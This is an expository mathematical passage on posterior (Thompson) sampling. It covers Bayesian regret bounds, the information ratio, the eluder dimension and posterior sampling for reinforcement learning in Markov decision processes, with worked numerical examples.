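An upper confidence bound algorithm satisfies U_t(A_t) ≥ U_t(A*) after every history, whatever θ is. For posterior sampling, the corresponding equality holds only on average over the agent's draw and its uncertainty about θ. A proof for posterior sampling therefore can't simply discard the cases where a bound fails, because failure depends on θ, and A_t and A* may have different distributions in the remaining cases. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh give both decompositions. If mean rewards lie between 0 and C and the probability that any confidence set fails is p, failures add CTp to the confidence-bound algorithm's regret bound and 2CTp to that of posterior sampling.

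Regret can also be low on average but occasionally very high. If average regret is at most B, Markov's inequality implies that regret exceeds B/δ with probability at most δ. For 99% confidence, this gives a bound of 100B. When the reward function comes from a Gaussian process, *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) reduces the factor 1/δ to 1/√δ by bounding the average squared regret. The bound for confidence-bound algorithms in this setting grows only like log(1/δ).

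Takeno and Iwazaki prove that posterior sampling cannot match this. In their example, two arms have Gaussian mean rewards with a correlation of 1/2, and the probability that regret reaches T/2 is at least a constant divided by T¹⁷. A bound that grew like log(1/δ) would make such a large regret much rarer. As they acknowledge, the exponent of 17 makes this limitation theoretical. At T = 100, the lower bound on the probability is already a constant divided by 10³⁴.

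If rewards change over time, posterior sampling can often have high regret even when its average regret is low. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) describes a case in which the optimal arm is the one with the lowest total loss over T rounds. Arm 1 loses 1 in each of the first T/3 rounds, while arm 2 loses nothing. After that, there is a 50% chance that neither arm loses anything more and a 50% chance that arm 2 loses 1 in every remaining round. Each arm is equally likely to be optimal overall, so posterior sampling takes arm 1 in about half of the first T/3 rounds and loses about T/6. If there are no more losses, its regret is about T/6. Otherwise, it soon switches to arm 1 and loses about T/6 less than if it had always taken arm 1. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average regret is close to zero.

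### When maximising the bound is too hard

Some problems have too many actions to list. Suppose an action consists of 50 settings, each between −1 and 1, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of the settings with unknown weights. The possible actions form a 50-dimensional cube, a simple polytope (a flat-sided region defined by linear inequalities). It has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

Posterior sampling draws one set of weights and maximises the weighted sum. For the cube, this means setting each variable to 1 if its drawn weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. For a general polytope, the maximisation is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently even when there are too many corners to check.

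An upper confidence bound algorithm would instead maximise the expected reward plus a multiple of its posterior standard deviation. The standard deviation is a convex function of the action, so the sum can have separate peaks at many corners. If all the expected weights are zero, the algorithm must find the corner with the most uncertain reward. This includes the NP-hard problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Russo and Van Roy make the same comparison for general polytopes.

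The regret bound for posterior sampling still holds in such cases, because the agent never has to find the action that maximises U_t. The proof uses the action-level description, in which A_t has the distribution of A*, while the agent uses the model-level description and never calculates the probability of any corner. However, posterior sampling requires a full probabilistic model, and Russo and Van Roy say a confidence-bound algorithm may be preferable when a simple and efficient one is available.

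### Many actions and the eluder dimension

The bound for finitely many actions is useless for the cube because K is too large. If mean rewards are linear in d unknown weights, trying one action also gives information about others. Existing confidence bounds for linear models then imply that posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of order d√T · log T, however many actions there are. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) sharpens this for Gaussian priors and noise by separating out the regret due to a vague prior. A vaguer prior increases the regret from initial exploration, but the regret in later rounds is of order σd√T, up to logarithms, where σ is the noise standard deviation.

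Russo and Van Roy extend the argument to other sets of reward functions using the eluder dimension. An action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions if any two functions in the set that nearly agree on those actions (the square root of the sum of their squared differences is at most ε) also differ by at most ε at a. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which none is ε′-dependent on its predecessors, for some ε′ ≥ ε. It limits how often the agent can take an action whose reward is still very uncertain given its data, and so limits the sum of the widths. It is at most K for K actions and of order d log(1/ε) for a linear model. If exactly one of n actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, the dimension is n, because observing a 0 rules out only that action. Always guessing 0 in this example predicts the reward of a randomly chosen action with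 an error rate of only 1/n, which shows why measures of complexity designed for prediction don't bound regret.

The eluder dimension can make a problem look harder than it is. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that it is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, a function that returns a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A different algorithm has a better guarantee for this case.

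Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove a similar result for logistic models, which are often used to predict clicks. Their lower bound on the dimension grows exponentially with S, the maximum size of the weights. The exponent is at most S/4,300, so the bound becomes large only when S is many thousands, whereas an S of 7 is enough to model click rates of one in a thousand. By measuring the dimension only among functions close to the true one, they remove the exponential factor from the main term of the regret bound, though it remains in a term that matters less as the number of rounds grows. They prove this for an algorithm that uses confidence bounds, not for posterior sampling.

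## How does the equivalence relate regret to learning which action is best?

The bounds in the previous section do not depend on what the agent believes at the start. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, Bubeck and Liu's bound is 4,430 whether the agent has no idea which action is best or is already 91% sure. In 2014, Russo and Van Roy proved a bound that is smaller when the agent is surer at the start. They argue that posterior sampling has high expected regret only in rounds where the agent can also expect to learn a lot about which action is optimal, and that the total amount to learn is limited.

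### Measuring what there is to learn

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about the optimal action:

H_t(A*) = −Σ_a α_t(a) · log α_t(a).

The entropy of the optimal action is zero when the agent is certain which action is best and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K actions are equally likely to be optimal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For the two treatments with posteriors Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,1), the optimal-action probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.637 nats.

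Mutual information is the amount by which an observation reduces entropy on average. Write Y_a for the outcome of action a. Then

I_t(A*; Y_a) = H_t(A*) − E[entropy of A* after observing Y_a].

If the next patient gets the second treatment, a success lowers the probability that the first is better to 1/2, and a failure raises it to 5/6. These results are equally likely and give entropies of 0.693 and 0.451 nats. The average is 0.572, so the expected information gain is 0.065 nats. Giving the first treatment again would yield only 0.031 nats. A single result can leave the agent less certain, as the success does here, but the expected gain is never negative.

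The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log( P(y)/Q(y) ).

It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Mutual information is an average of such divergences. It compares the outcomes the agent would expect from action a if it knew that action b was optimal with the outcomes it expects now:

I_t(A*; Y_a) = Σ_b α_t(b) · D( P(Y_a | A* = b) ‖ P(Y_a) ),

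where all probabilities are conditional on the history. An action is therefore informative if its outcomes depend strongly on which action is best. For the two treatments, the success probabilities are:

| What the agent knows | First treatment | Second treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the history | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The first is better | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| The second is better | 1/2 | 3/4 |

For the second treatment, the divergences are 0.032 if the first is better and 0.131 if the second is. Their average, weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, is again 0.065 nats.

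### The information ratio

Information-directed sampling minimises the information ratio, but every rule has one:

Γ_t = (expected regret in round t)² / (expected information gain in round t).

The information ratio is the square of the expected regret in a round divided by the expected information gained about which action is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, a 2017 paper, describes it as roughly the regret incurred per bit of that information. Squaring the regret makes it comparable to information, because a small difference δ between two success probabilities produces a divergence proportional to δ².

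For the two treatments, posterior sampling has an expected regret of 5/36 and an expected gain of 2/3 · 0.031 + 1/3 · 0.065 = 0.042 nats, so the ratio of squared regret to gain is 0.46. A greedy agent's ratio can be infinite. This happens with the 0.6 arm and the all-or-nothing arm, where the greedy agent learns nothing. In the first round of that problem, posterior sampling has an expected regret of 0.25 and an expected gain of 0.35 nats, so its ratio is 0.18.

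Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ. Write r_t for the expected regret in round t given the history and I_t for the expected gain. By definition, r_t = √(Γ_t · I_t), so

Bayesian regret = E Σ_t r_t ≤ √Γ · E Σ_t √I_t ≤ √(Γ · T · E Σ_t I_t) ≤ √(Γ · H(A*) · T).

The second inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For a given total gain, the sum of the square roots is largest when every round contributes equally. The last inequality holds because the expected gains add up to the initial entropy minus the expected final entropy, and the final entropy cannot be negative.

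None of these steps uses matching, so the bound holds for any algorithm with a bounded ratio. Matching keeps the ratio small for posterior sampling.

### The two uses of matching

Let R_a be the reward of action a. An agent that always took the optimal action would expect Σ_a α_t(a) · E[R_a | A* = a] in this round. The actual agent chooses with fresh randomness, so it expects Σ_a P(A_t = a) · E[R_a]. Posterior sampling makes P(A_t = a) equal to α_t(a), which puts the same weights in both sums:

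expected regret = Σ_a α_t(a) · ( E[R_a | A* = a] − E[R_a] ).

Regret is thus the average amount by which learning that action a is optimal would raise a's expected reward. For the two treatments, this is 2/3 · (3/4 − 2/3) + 1/3 · (3/4 − 1/2) = 5/36.

Matching also simplifies the information gain. The agent's choice reveals nothing about A* by itself, so the expected gain is Σ_a P(A_t = a) · I_t(A*; Y_a). Replacing P(A_t = a) with α_t(a) and writing out the mutual information gives

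expected gain = Σ_a Σ_b α_t(a) · α_t(b) · D( P(Y_a | A* = b) ‖ P(Y_a) ).

The double sum covers every pair of actions, including the pairs with a = b that determine the regret. If learning that a is optimal would greatly raise its expected reward, then the outcomes of a are informative, and posterior sampling takes a often enough to learn from them. Another rule might rarely take an action that is likely to be optimal, and that action would then add a lot to the regret but little to the information gain.

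### Why the ratio is at most K/2

The remaining ingredient is Pinsker's inequality. If rewards lie in an interval of length 1, the squared difference between the means of two reward distributions is at most half the divergence between them. Write Δ(a,b) = E[R_a | A* = b] − E[R_a], and drop the subscript t. Then

(expected regret)² = [ Σ_a α(a) · Δ(a,a) ]²
≤ K · Σ_a α(a)² · Δ(a,a)²
≤ K · Σ_a Σ_b α(a) · α(b) · Δ(a,b)²
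≤ (K/2) · Σ_a Σ_b α(a) · α(b) · D( P(Y_a | A* = b) ‖ P(Y_a) )
= (K/2) · expected gain.

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz again. The second holds because the added terms, those with a ≠ b, are nonnegative. The third is Pinsker's inequality. Dividing by the expected gain gives Γ_t ≤ K/2 after every history.

For the two treatments, the four quantities are 0.0193, 0.0201, 0.0394 and 0.0419, so most of the slack comes from adding the pairs with a ≠ b. The first line of this proof in Russo and Van Roy's text has a misprint that squares each difference instead of the whole sum. That would make the first line 0.0255 for the two treatments, which is more than its supposed bound of 0.0201.

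The argument also covers unbounded rewards if they are σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The bound on the ratio then becomes 2Kσ². A reward in an interval of length 1 has σ of at most 1/2, so the bound is again K/2.

Several later papers reuse the proof. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) applies it to an agent that sees some context before choosing, so the agent's choice has to match the probability that an action is optimal for that context. *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (2025) extends the analysis to a wider class of probability-matching algorithms. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) bounds the ratio by 32 · R_max² · K · M for problems with M objectives and rewards between 0 and R_max. With one objective and R_max = 1, this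 is 64 times the bound above.

### What the bound gives

Combining the two results gives

Bayesian regret ≤ √( ½ · K · H(A*) · T ).

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 339 if every action is equally likely to be optimal. If one action has probability 0.91 of being optimal and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.50 nats and the bound falls to 158. The bound approaches zero as the agent becomes certain which action is best.

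Bubeck and Liu's bound of 14√(KT) has no log K factor, so it grows more slowly with the number of actions than the entropy bound does. But it is smaller only if log K exceeds 392, which requires more than 10¹⁷⁰ actions.

The ratio is at most K/2 under any posterior, so the entropy bound applies from any round onward. For an agent that already has data, the bound uses the entropy of the best action under the current posterior instead of the prior, and the number of rounds left instead of T. This shows how much past data improves the guarantee for future decisions.

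### When one action gives information about others

With K actions and no known links between them, the agent may have to try each one. At the other extreme is full information, where the agent sees what every action would have earned. An investor choosing among portfolios of public securities is in this position. The information gain is then the same whichever action the agent takes, and the factor K drops out of the proof. The ratio is at most 1/2 for any number of actions. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are:

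| Prior on the optimal action | Agent sees only its own reward | Agent sees every action's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 339 | 107 |
| 0.91 for one action, 0.01 for each other | 158 | 50 |

Linear models with d unknown weights fall in between. Russo and Van Roy arrange the numbers √(α(a)α(b)) · Δ(a,b) in a K × K matrix. The diagonal entries add up to the expected regret, and by Pinsker's inequality the sum of all the squared entries is at most half the expected gain. For any matrix, the square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. The rank is at most K, so the ratio is at most K/2, as before. In a linear model, Δ(a,b) is the inner product of a's feature vector and the change in the expected weights on learning that b is optimal. The rank is therefore at most d, and the ratio at most d/2.

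The cube of 50 settings from the previous section has 2⁵⁰ corners, so the K/2 bound on the ratio is about 6 × 10¹⁴, while the linear bound is 25. The entropy is at most 50 · log 2, or 34.7 nats, so if rewards lie in an interval of length 1, the regret over a million rounds is at most about 29,400, or 0.03 per round. Under the hardest priors for action sets of this kind, no algorithm can achieve a slower rate of regret growth, so only the constant can improve.

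More detailed feedback lowers the ratio further. Suppose an agent funds 10 of 100 projects in each round and earns their average return. If it sees only the average, the ratio is at most 50. If it sees each funded project's return, and the returns are independent given the history, the ratio is at most d/(2m²), where d is the number of projects and m is the number funded. Here that limit is 1/2, the same as under full information, even though the agent sees nothing about the other 90 projects. With about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of 10 projects, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds falls from about 3,900 to about 390.

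### Continuous actions

The entropy of A* can be infinite when the actions form a continuum. For example, a doctor choosing a dose between 0 and 1 would need infinitely many bits to identify the best one exactly, so the entropy bound is infinite too. But a dose close to the best one is nearly as good, and finding one takes only finitely many bits.

Russo and Van Roy suggest a modified algorithm that rounds A* to a finite grid and chooses each grid point with the posterior probability that A* rounds to it. Its regret bound contains the entropy of the rounded action plus a term for the rounding error. For a linear model with d unknown weights, the modified algorithm's regret is of order d√(T log T) when T is at least d.

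Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, do the rounding only in the proof. They divide the models into cells, such that acting on one model when another in the same cell is true costs at most ε. They then compare posterior sampling with an imaginary agent that aims to learn only which cell contains the true model. By choosing representative models from each cell carefully, they ensure that this agent's expected regret in the round is at most ε lower than that of posterior sampling, and that it learns no more about the cell. If ψ is the cell that contains the true model, posterior sampling therefore satisfies

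Bayesian regret ≤ √( Γ · H(ψ) · T ) + ε · T,

where Γ now bounds the imaginary agent's ratio.

Dong and Van Roy prove this for finitely many models. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* extends the proof to continuous models and actions. The key step is showing that a random choice between two representatives per cell is enough, however many actions the cell contains.

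Suppose the doctor's dose a cures a patient with probability 1 − (a − θ)², where θ is the best dose. If we divide the possible doses into 100 cells of width 0.01, any dose in the cell containing θ lowers the cure probability by at most 0.0001. Identifying that cell takes at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of information. The ratio is at most 1 because the uncertain part of the cure probability is linear in two unknown quantities, θ and θ². Over 10,000 patients, posterior sampling therefore loses at most √(4.6 · 10,000) + 1, or about 216, cures compared with always giving the best dose.

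For linear models with d weights, where the actions and weights lie in a ball of radius 1, Dong and Van Roy's bound on regret over T rounds is of order d√(T log T), regardless of the number of actions. The best possible worst-case rate is d√T. The 2025 extension gives a bound of the same order as Dong and Van Roy's for continuous actions, with slightly better constants. With ten weights and 10,000 rounds, Dong and Van Roy's bound is about 1,950 and the extension's is about 1,930 under the same assumptions.

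Dong and Van Roy's result for logistic models is less secure because it depends on a conjecture about the information ratio that they support only with computations. Their bound levels off at 2d√(T log 3) as the logistic curve gets steeper. Earlier bounds grow without limit, which is odd because rewards become almost deterministic and should be easier to learn from.

An agent can also use compression when it acts, as in satisficing Thompson sampling. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) proves that, in a version that recomputes its target every round, the expected information needed to reach the target never increases from one round to the next.

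A wide Gaussian prior can inflate an information-theoretic regret bound. In the bound Kalkanlı and Özgür proved in 2020, the prior's total variance multiplies the √T term. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* avoids this by putting the effect of a vague prior in a separate term. For ten weights with a prior variance of 10 each, a noise variance of 1, actions of length at most 1 and 10,000 rounds, the main term falls from about 10,050 to about 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The newer proof uses the equivalence at the level of models instead of the information ratio. The best reward in the drawn model has the same expected value as the best reward in the true one, so the expected regret equals the average amount by which the drawn model overestimates the chosen action's reward.

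### How tight the entropy bound is

Actual regret can be far lower than the entropy bound. In the example with the 0.6 arm and the all-or-nothing arm, posterior sampling loses 0.5 in total, however many rounds there are. Even with the exact ratio of 0.18, the bound for 10,000 rounds is 35. The gap arises because the Cauchy-Schwarz step allows for learning spread evenly over all 10,000 rounds, while the agent here learns everything from one try of the second arm.

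Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021), in *A Bit Better?*, examine how much this kind of proof could be improved. They consider K arms, one of which has a slightly higher success probability than the rest, and show that the ratio can be at least K/20 for every algorithm. The limit of K/2 is therefore within a factor of ten of the best possible. However, they also prove that in the same problems posterior sampling's ratio is at most 8 with a probability that approaches 1 as the agent learns. This gives a regret bound of 6√(2KT), which has no log K term but is smaller than the entropy bound only if log K exceeds 144.

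A different measure of uncertainty removes log K more easily. Devraj and colleagues review a proof that replaces entropy with Tsallis entropy, a quantity based on Σ_a √α(a), and gives a regret bound of √(2KT) for every prior. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 447, while the bound from ordinary entropy is at most 339. For a uniform prior, the Tsallis bound is smaller only when there are at least 55 actions.

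When Russo and Van Roy published their bound, they knew of no general lower bound that depended on the prior. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) gives one of order √(K · H(A*) · T / log K), which matches the entropy bound up to a factor of √(log K). It can hold only for hard problems with a given entropy, not for all of them, since regret in the all-or-nothing example never exceeds 0.5. It also assumes that the agent's choice probabilities differ from the prior by a minimum amount in every round. Posterior sampling violates this assumption in round one, when its choice probabilities equal the prior. Shufaro and colleagues argue that any algorithm that learns the optimal action satisfies it.

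### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári applied the information ratio to losses that are convex functions of a d-dimensional action. They showed that posterior sampling can fail catastrophically on general convex losses in high dimensions. They also proved a regret bound of order d^2.5 · √T, up to logarithms, for convex losses that depend on the action only through a weighted sum of its coordinates and never decrease as that sum grows. The bound holds even if the weights and the shape of the curve are unknown.

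They guessed that the curve did not have to be monotone. Li (2026) proved them right in *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits*, with a bound of order d^4.5 · √T. This covers cases like the dose, where both too little and too much are harmful. The proof limits how many loss functions can be mutually uninformative, meaning that trying the best action for one reveals almost nothing about whether another is true. In ten dimensions, there can be at most 351 such functions, and Li constructs an example with 110. Since a curve can have many lowest points, the algorithm needs a rule for breaking ties. Li's bound holds for any rule fixed in advance, but not for one that depends on the history.

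The result settles a question of principle, but its bound is useless as a numerical guarantee. Even in one dimension, the constants are so large that the bound exceeds the number of rounds unless there are more than 10¹⁵ rounds.

All these bounds compare the agent with someone who already knows the best action. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) instead compares the agent with the best possible learner and counts mistakes (rounds in which the agent does not take the optimal arm). It proves that if the arms are independent, posterior sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy. This confirms a 2014 conjecture that had been proved only for two arms. An early version of the AI model GPT-5.6 found the proof.

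Probability matching explains the factor of two. If one of two arms is better with probability p ≥ 1/2, posterior sampling chooses the worse arm with probability 2p(1 − p), as in Thompson's derivation, compared with 1 − p for an agent that takes the arm more likely to be better. With one round left, the ratio of these probabilities is 2p, which approaches 2 as p approaches 1.

For longer problems, Sellke and Valiant show that the fewest mistakes any policy can expect to make is at least half of posterior sampling's chance of a mistake now, plus the fewest expected mistakes in the remaining rounds after observing an arm that posterior sampling picked. Applying this inequality round by round gives the factor of two. To prove it, they take two independent draws from the posterior, one for the true world and one for the agent's sampled model, and swap the arms that the policy has not tried. Since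 the draws have the same distribution and the arms are independent, the swap leaves all probabilities unchanged.

The guarantee also holds when later mistakes are discounted. But it counts a mistake that loses 0.001 in expected reward the same as one that loses 0.5, so it does not bound regret relative to the best policy. The guarantee also fails without independence. In the earlier example with 100 actions and an extra one that reveals which is good, posterior sampling makes 49.5 mistakes on average, while an agent that starts with the revealing action makes one.

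## Does the equivalence hold when choices are linked through states?

In the problems so far, an action changes only what the agent knows. In a Markov decision process, it also affects the state in which the agent chooses next. An episode lasts H steps (H without a subscript denotes this length here, not a history or an entropy). At each step, the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and receives a reward, and the process moves at random to a new state. The unknown model M consists of the mean rewards and transition probabilities, which depend on the current state and action and, in some versions, on the step number.

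An action may now be worth taking only because of the state it leads to. For example, a drug may make a patient feel worse this month but help them respond better to treatment next month. The agent therefore needs a policy, which assigns an action to every state at every step. V(M, π) denotes the expected total reward in one episode when the agent follows policy π in model M.

An agent that knew M could find an optimal policy by working backwards from the last step. The value of taking action a in state s at step h is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

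Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V_{h+1}(s′), where V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s,a) and V_{H+1} = 0.

The optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q_h(s,a).

### Drawing a whole policy

The equivalence carries over if we treat a whole policy as a single action. With a fixed rule for ties, every model has one selected optimal policy, π*(M). Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) draws a model M_k from the posterior at the start of episode k and follows π_k = π*(M_k) until the episode ends. This is Strens's method, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave it this name and its first regret bound. The proof for bandits works unchanged with π* in place of a*, so for every policy π

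P(π_k = π | history) = P(π*(M) = π | history).

Guo and colleagues found mostly informal mentions of this result in earlier work. They prove it, including when there are ties. The proof covers an agent that breaks ties at random at every step and one that breaks them once and keeps that choice for as long as it keeps the sampled model.

Computing the probability that each policy is optimal is infeasible even for small problems. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰⁰ policies, or about 10¹²⁰. PSRL needs only one draw from the posterior and 800 values of Q_h(s,a).

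### Redrawing at every step

Matching probabilities separately at each step gives a different rule. Suppose an episode consists of H moves, each left or right, and the state records the moves made so far. Two models are equally likely. One gives a reward of 1 if every move was left and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for right. The agent sees no reward until the end of the episode. After a wrong move, left and right are equally good, and the tie rule picks the direction that the model rewards. The selected optimal policy is therefore "always left" in one model and "always right" in the other.

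PSRL draws one direction and keeps to it for the whole episode, so it succeeds with probability 1/2. An agent that draws a new model before every move has to draw the right one H times in a row, which has probability 2^(−H), or about 0.001 for H = 10. This agent matches probabilities at each step, because left is optimal with probability 1/2 and it goes left with probability 1/2. But it draws its moves independently, although the optimal moves all go in the same direction. Almost all of its episodes therefore mix left and right, which is not optimal in either model. Drawing the mean rewards of correlated arms separately is the same kind of mistake.

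The redrawing agent also learns much more slowly. A mixed episode gives a reward of 0 in both models, so it doesn't help identify the correct one. With H = 10, the agent takes 512 episodes on average to produce one with all its moves in the same direction, and by the end of that episode it has lost an average of 511.5 in reward. PSRL identifies the correct model after one episode and loses 0.5 on average.

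The redrawing agent's results also depend on the tie rule. If ties always go left, then after a first move to the left, the greedy action is left under both models for the rest of the episode. The agent's chance of success rises to about 1/2 when left is correct but stays at 0.001 when right is correct. PSRL succeeds half the time under either tie rule.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) gives an example that doesn't depend on ties. An agent starts at one end of a chain of L states. In each state it can move along the chain for a tiny negative reward or leave for a reward of zero. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. If the reward there is −1, leaving is optimal in every state, so an agent that matches the probability of optimality separately in each state leaves with probability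 1/2 at every state. The number of episodes it needs to reach the end grows like 2^L. PSRL needs two on average, and an agent that planned perfectly would reach the end in the first episode.

Keeping the same draw also has a disadvantage. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and an episode has 100 steps. The first reward reveals which action is better, but PSRL doesn't use that information until the next episode, so it loses 50 on average. Redrawing at every step loses 0.5. Guo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an up-to-date posterior and a consistent policy. When a task has no natural episodes, someone has to decide how long the agent should keep a draw. Osband and colleagues suggest using an earlier algorithm's rule, which is to start a new episode whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

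### Conditioning on earlier choices

An agent can randomise at each step and still behave exactly like PSRL if it takes its earlier choices in the episode into account. Suppose it took actions a₁, …, a_{h−1} in states s₁, …, s_{h−1} and is now in state s_h. It should take action a with probability

P( π_k takes a in s_h | π_k takes a₁ in s₁, …, a_{h−1} in s_{h−1} ),

computed from the posterior at the start of the episode. Multiplying these probabilities over all H steps gives the probability that a single drawn policy would take all the recorded actions in the recorded states. Both agents face the same transition probabilities, so they produce every possible episode with the same probability.

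In the left-right example, the agent's first move is left with probability 1/2. If it moves left first, it must have drawn the model that rewards left, so it moves left with probability 1 at every later step. The agent's moves are evidence about which model it drew, not about which model is true. An agent that redraws at every step discards this evidence.

In game theory, a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before play begins, while a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets earlier information or moves, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same outcome probabilities, and vice versa. Within an episode, PSRL is a mixed strategy, and the formula above is its behavioural counterpart. Redrawing at every step is also a behavioural strategy, but in the left-right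 example its mixed counterpart makes all 2^H sequences of moves equally likely.

The equivalence can fail without perfect recall. Suppose the agent in the left-right example knows only the number of the current step and goes left at step h with probability p_h. It succeeds with probability p₁ · … · p_H if left is correct and (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − p_H) if right is correct. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the product of these two probabilities is at most 4^(−H), so at least one of them is no more than 2^(−H). No choice of the p_h therefore gives the agent PSRL's success probability of 1/2 in both models.

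### The regret identity

The equivalence between policies also simplifies the regret. Write E_k for an expectation given everything the agent has seen before episode k. The expected regret in the episode is

E_k[ V(M, π*(M)) − V(M, π_k) ].

As in the linear-Gaussian bandit, the best values in the true and drawn models, V(M, π*(M)) and V(M_k, π_k), have the same expectation. Replacing one with the other gives

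expected regret = E_k[ V(M_k, π_k) − V(M, π_k) ].

Expected regret is therefore the average amount by which the drawn model overestimates the reward of the policy the agent follows. In the left-right example, the drawn model always predicts a reward of 1 and the policy earns 1/2 on average, so the expected regret is 1/2. The identity fails for an agent that redraws at every step, because the agent does not follow the optimal policy of any one drawn model.

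As in the bandit decomposition, the unknown optimal choice has dropped out, and following the policy produces the data that correct the error.

The error splits into contributions from single steps. Let V_k(s′) be the value that the drawn model assigns to the rest of the episode from state s′, and let P_k and P be the drawn and true transition probabilities. At one step, the drawn model can be wrong about the reward, and it can be wrong about the next state, which adds

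Σ_s′ [ P_k(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ] · V_k(s′).

Suppose that, under the drawn model, the agent has a 0.8 chance of reaching a state worth 5 and otherwise gets nothing. If the true chance is 0.6, the drawn model overestimates the policy's value by 0.2 · 5 = 1 at this step. The rest of the overestimate is the difference between the drawn and true models' values from the next state onwards, which we can split in the same way. The expected regret is therefore the expected sum of the one-step errors over the states the agent actually visits.

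### From the first bound to the best rate

Osband and colleagues bound the one-step errors with a set of plausible models, whose rewards and transition probabilities lie close to the observed averages. The true model lies in this set with high probability, and the drawn model does with the same probability because the history determines the set. After n visits to a state-action pair, the plausible transition probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by a total of order √(S/n), where S is the number of states. Multiplying by H, the largest possible value of an episode, and summing over all visits gives, for any prior, a Bayesian regret of order HS√(AT) up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and T is the total number of steps.

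In simulations, PSRL did much better than UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar guarantee. In RiverSwim, a standard test, a swimmer can drift left for a small reward or swim right against the current for a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps, in episodes of 20 steps, PSRL had a total regret of 69 and UCRL2 had 1,260.

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, attribute much of the gap between posterior sampling and optimistic algorithms to how the optimistic ones add up uncertainty across states. Suppose the agent moves at random to one of 100 states and has estimated the reward of each to within about 0.1, with independent errors. These errors mostly cancel, so the average reward is uncertain by only about 0.01. An algorithm that is optimistic about each state separately adds 0.1 to every estimate, so it overestimates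 the average by about 0.1. A posterior draw is too high for some states and too low for others, so its average is off by only about 0.01. An optimistic algorithm could in principle treat the states jointly, but Osband and Van Roy argue that this would probably make the optimisation intractable.

They used this observation to reduce the bound to H√(SAT). Their proof requires independent Dirichlet priors on the transition probabilities (the Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes). They conjectured that the true rate was √(HSAT), and simulations on chains of up to 100 states fitted this well. Learning time grew roughly as the cube of the chain's length for PSRL and roughly as the fifth power for UCRL2.

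In September 2026, Goo and Hong, in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that PSRL attains the best possible worst-case rate under any prior, including one that links all the rewards and transitions. Their main theorem covers processes whose rules can differ from step to step. Such processes have H times as many unknowns, so the best possible rate is higher by a factor of √H. For K episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

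| Result | Prior | Rules | Bound on Bayesian regret | Best possible rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Osband and colleagues | Any | Same at every step | S√(AH³K) | √(SAH²K) |
| Osband and Van Roy | Independent Dirichlet transitions | Same at every step | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH²K) |
| Goo and Hong | Any | Can differ between steps | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH³K) |

Optimistic algorithms had already reached the best rate, and Osband and Van Roy had shown that the guarantees of many optimistic algorithms also hold for PSRL, up to a factor of about two. But their result requires the optimistic values to come from a single plausible model. Goo and Hong note that UCBVI, which reaches the best rate, doesn't meet this condition, because it adds a bonus at each step of the backward calculation, so its values may not belong to any one model. Proofs based on the information ratio had not established the best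 rate for PSRL either. The closest, from 2023, assumes that the steps are independent under the prior, and its bound includes an extra constant that can be large for some priors.

The difficulty is that P_k and V_k come from the same draw. For a fixed list of state values v, the average of v over n observed next states is off by about √(variance of v / n), however many states there are. But V_k changes with the sampled model, and a model with unusually favourable transitions also tends to have unusually high values. A bound that covers every possible list of values at once is larger by a factor of √S.

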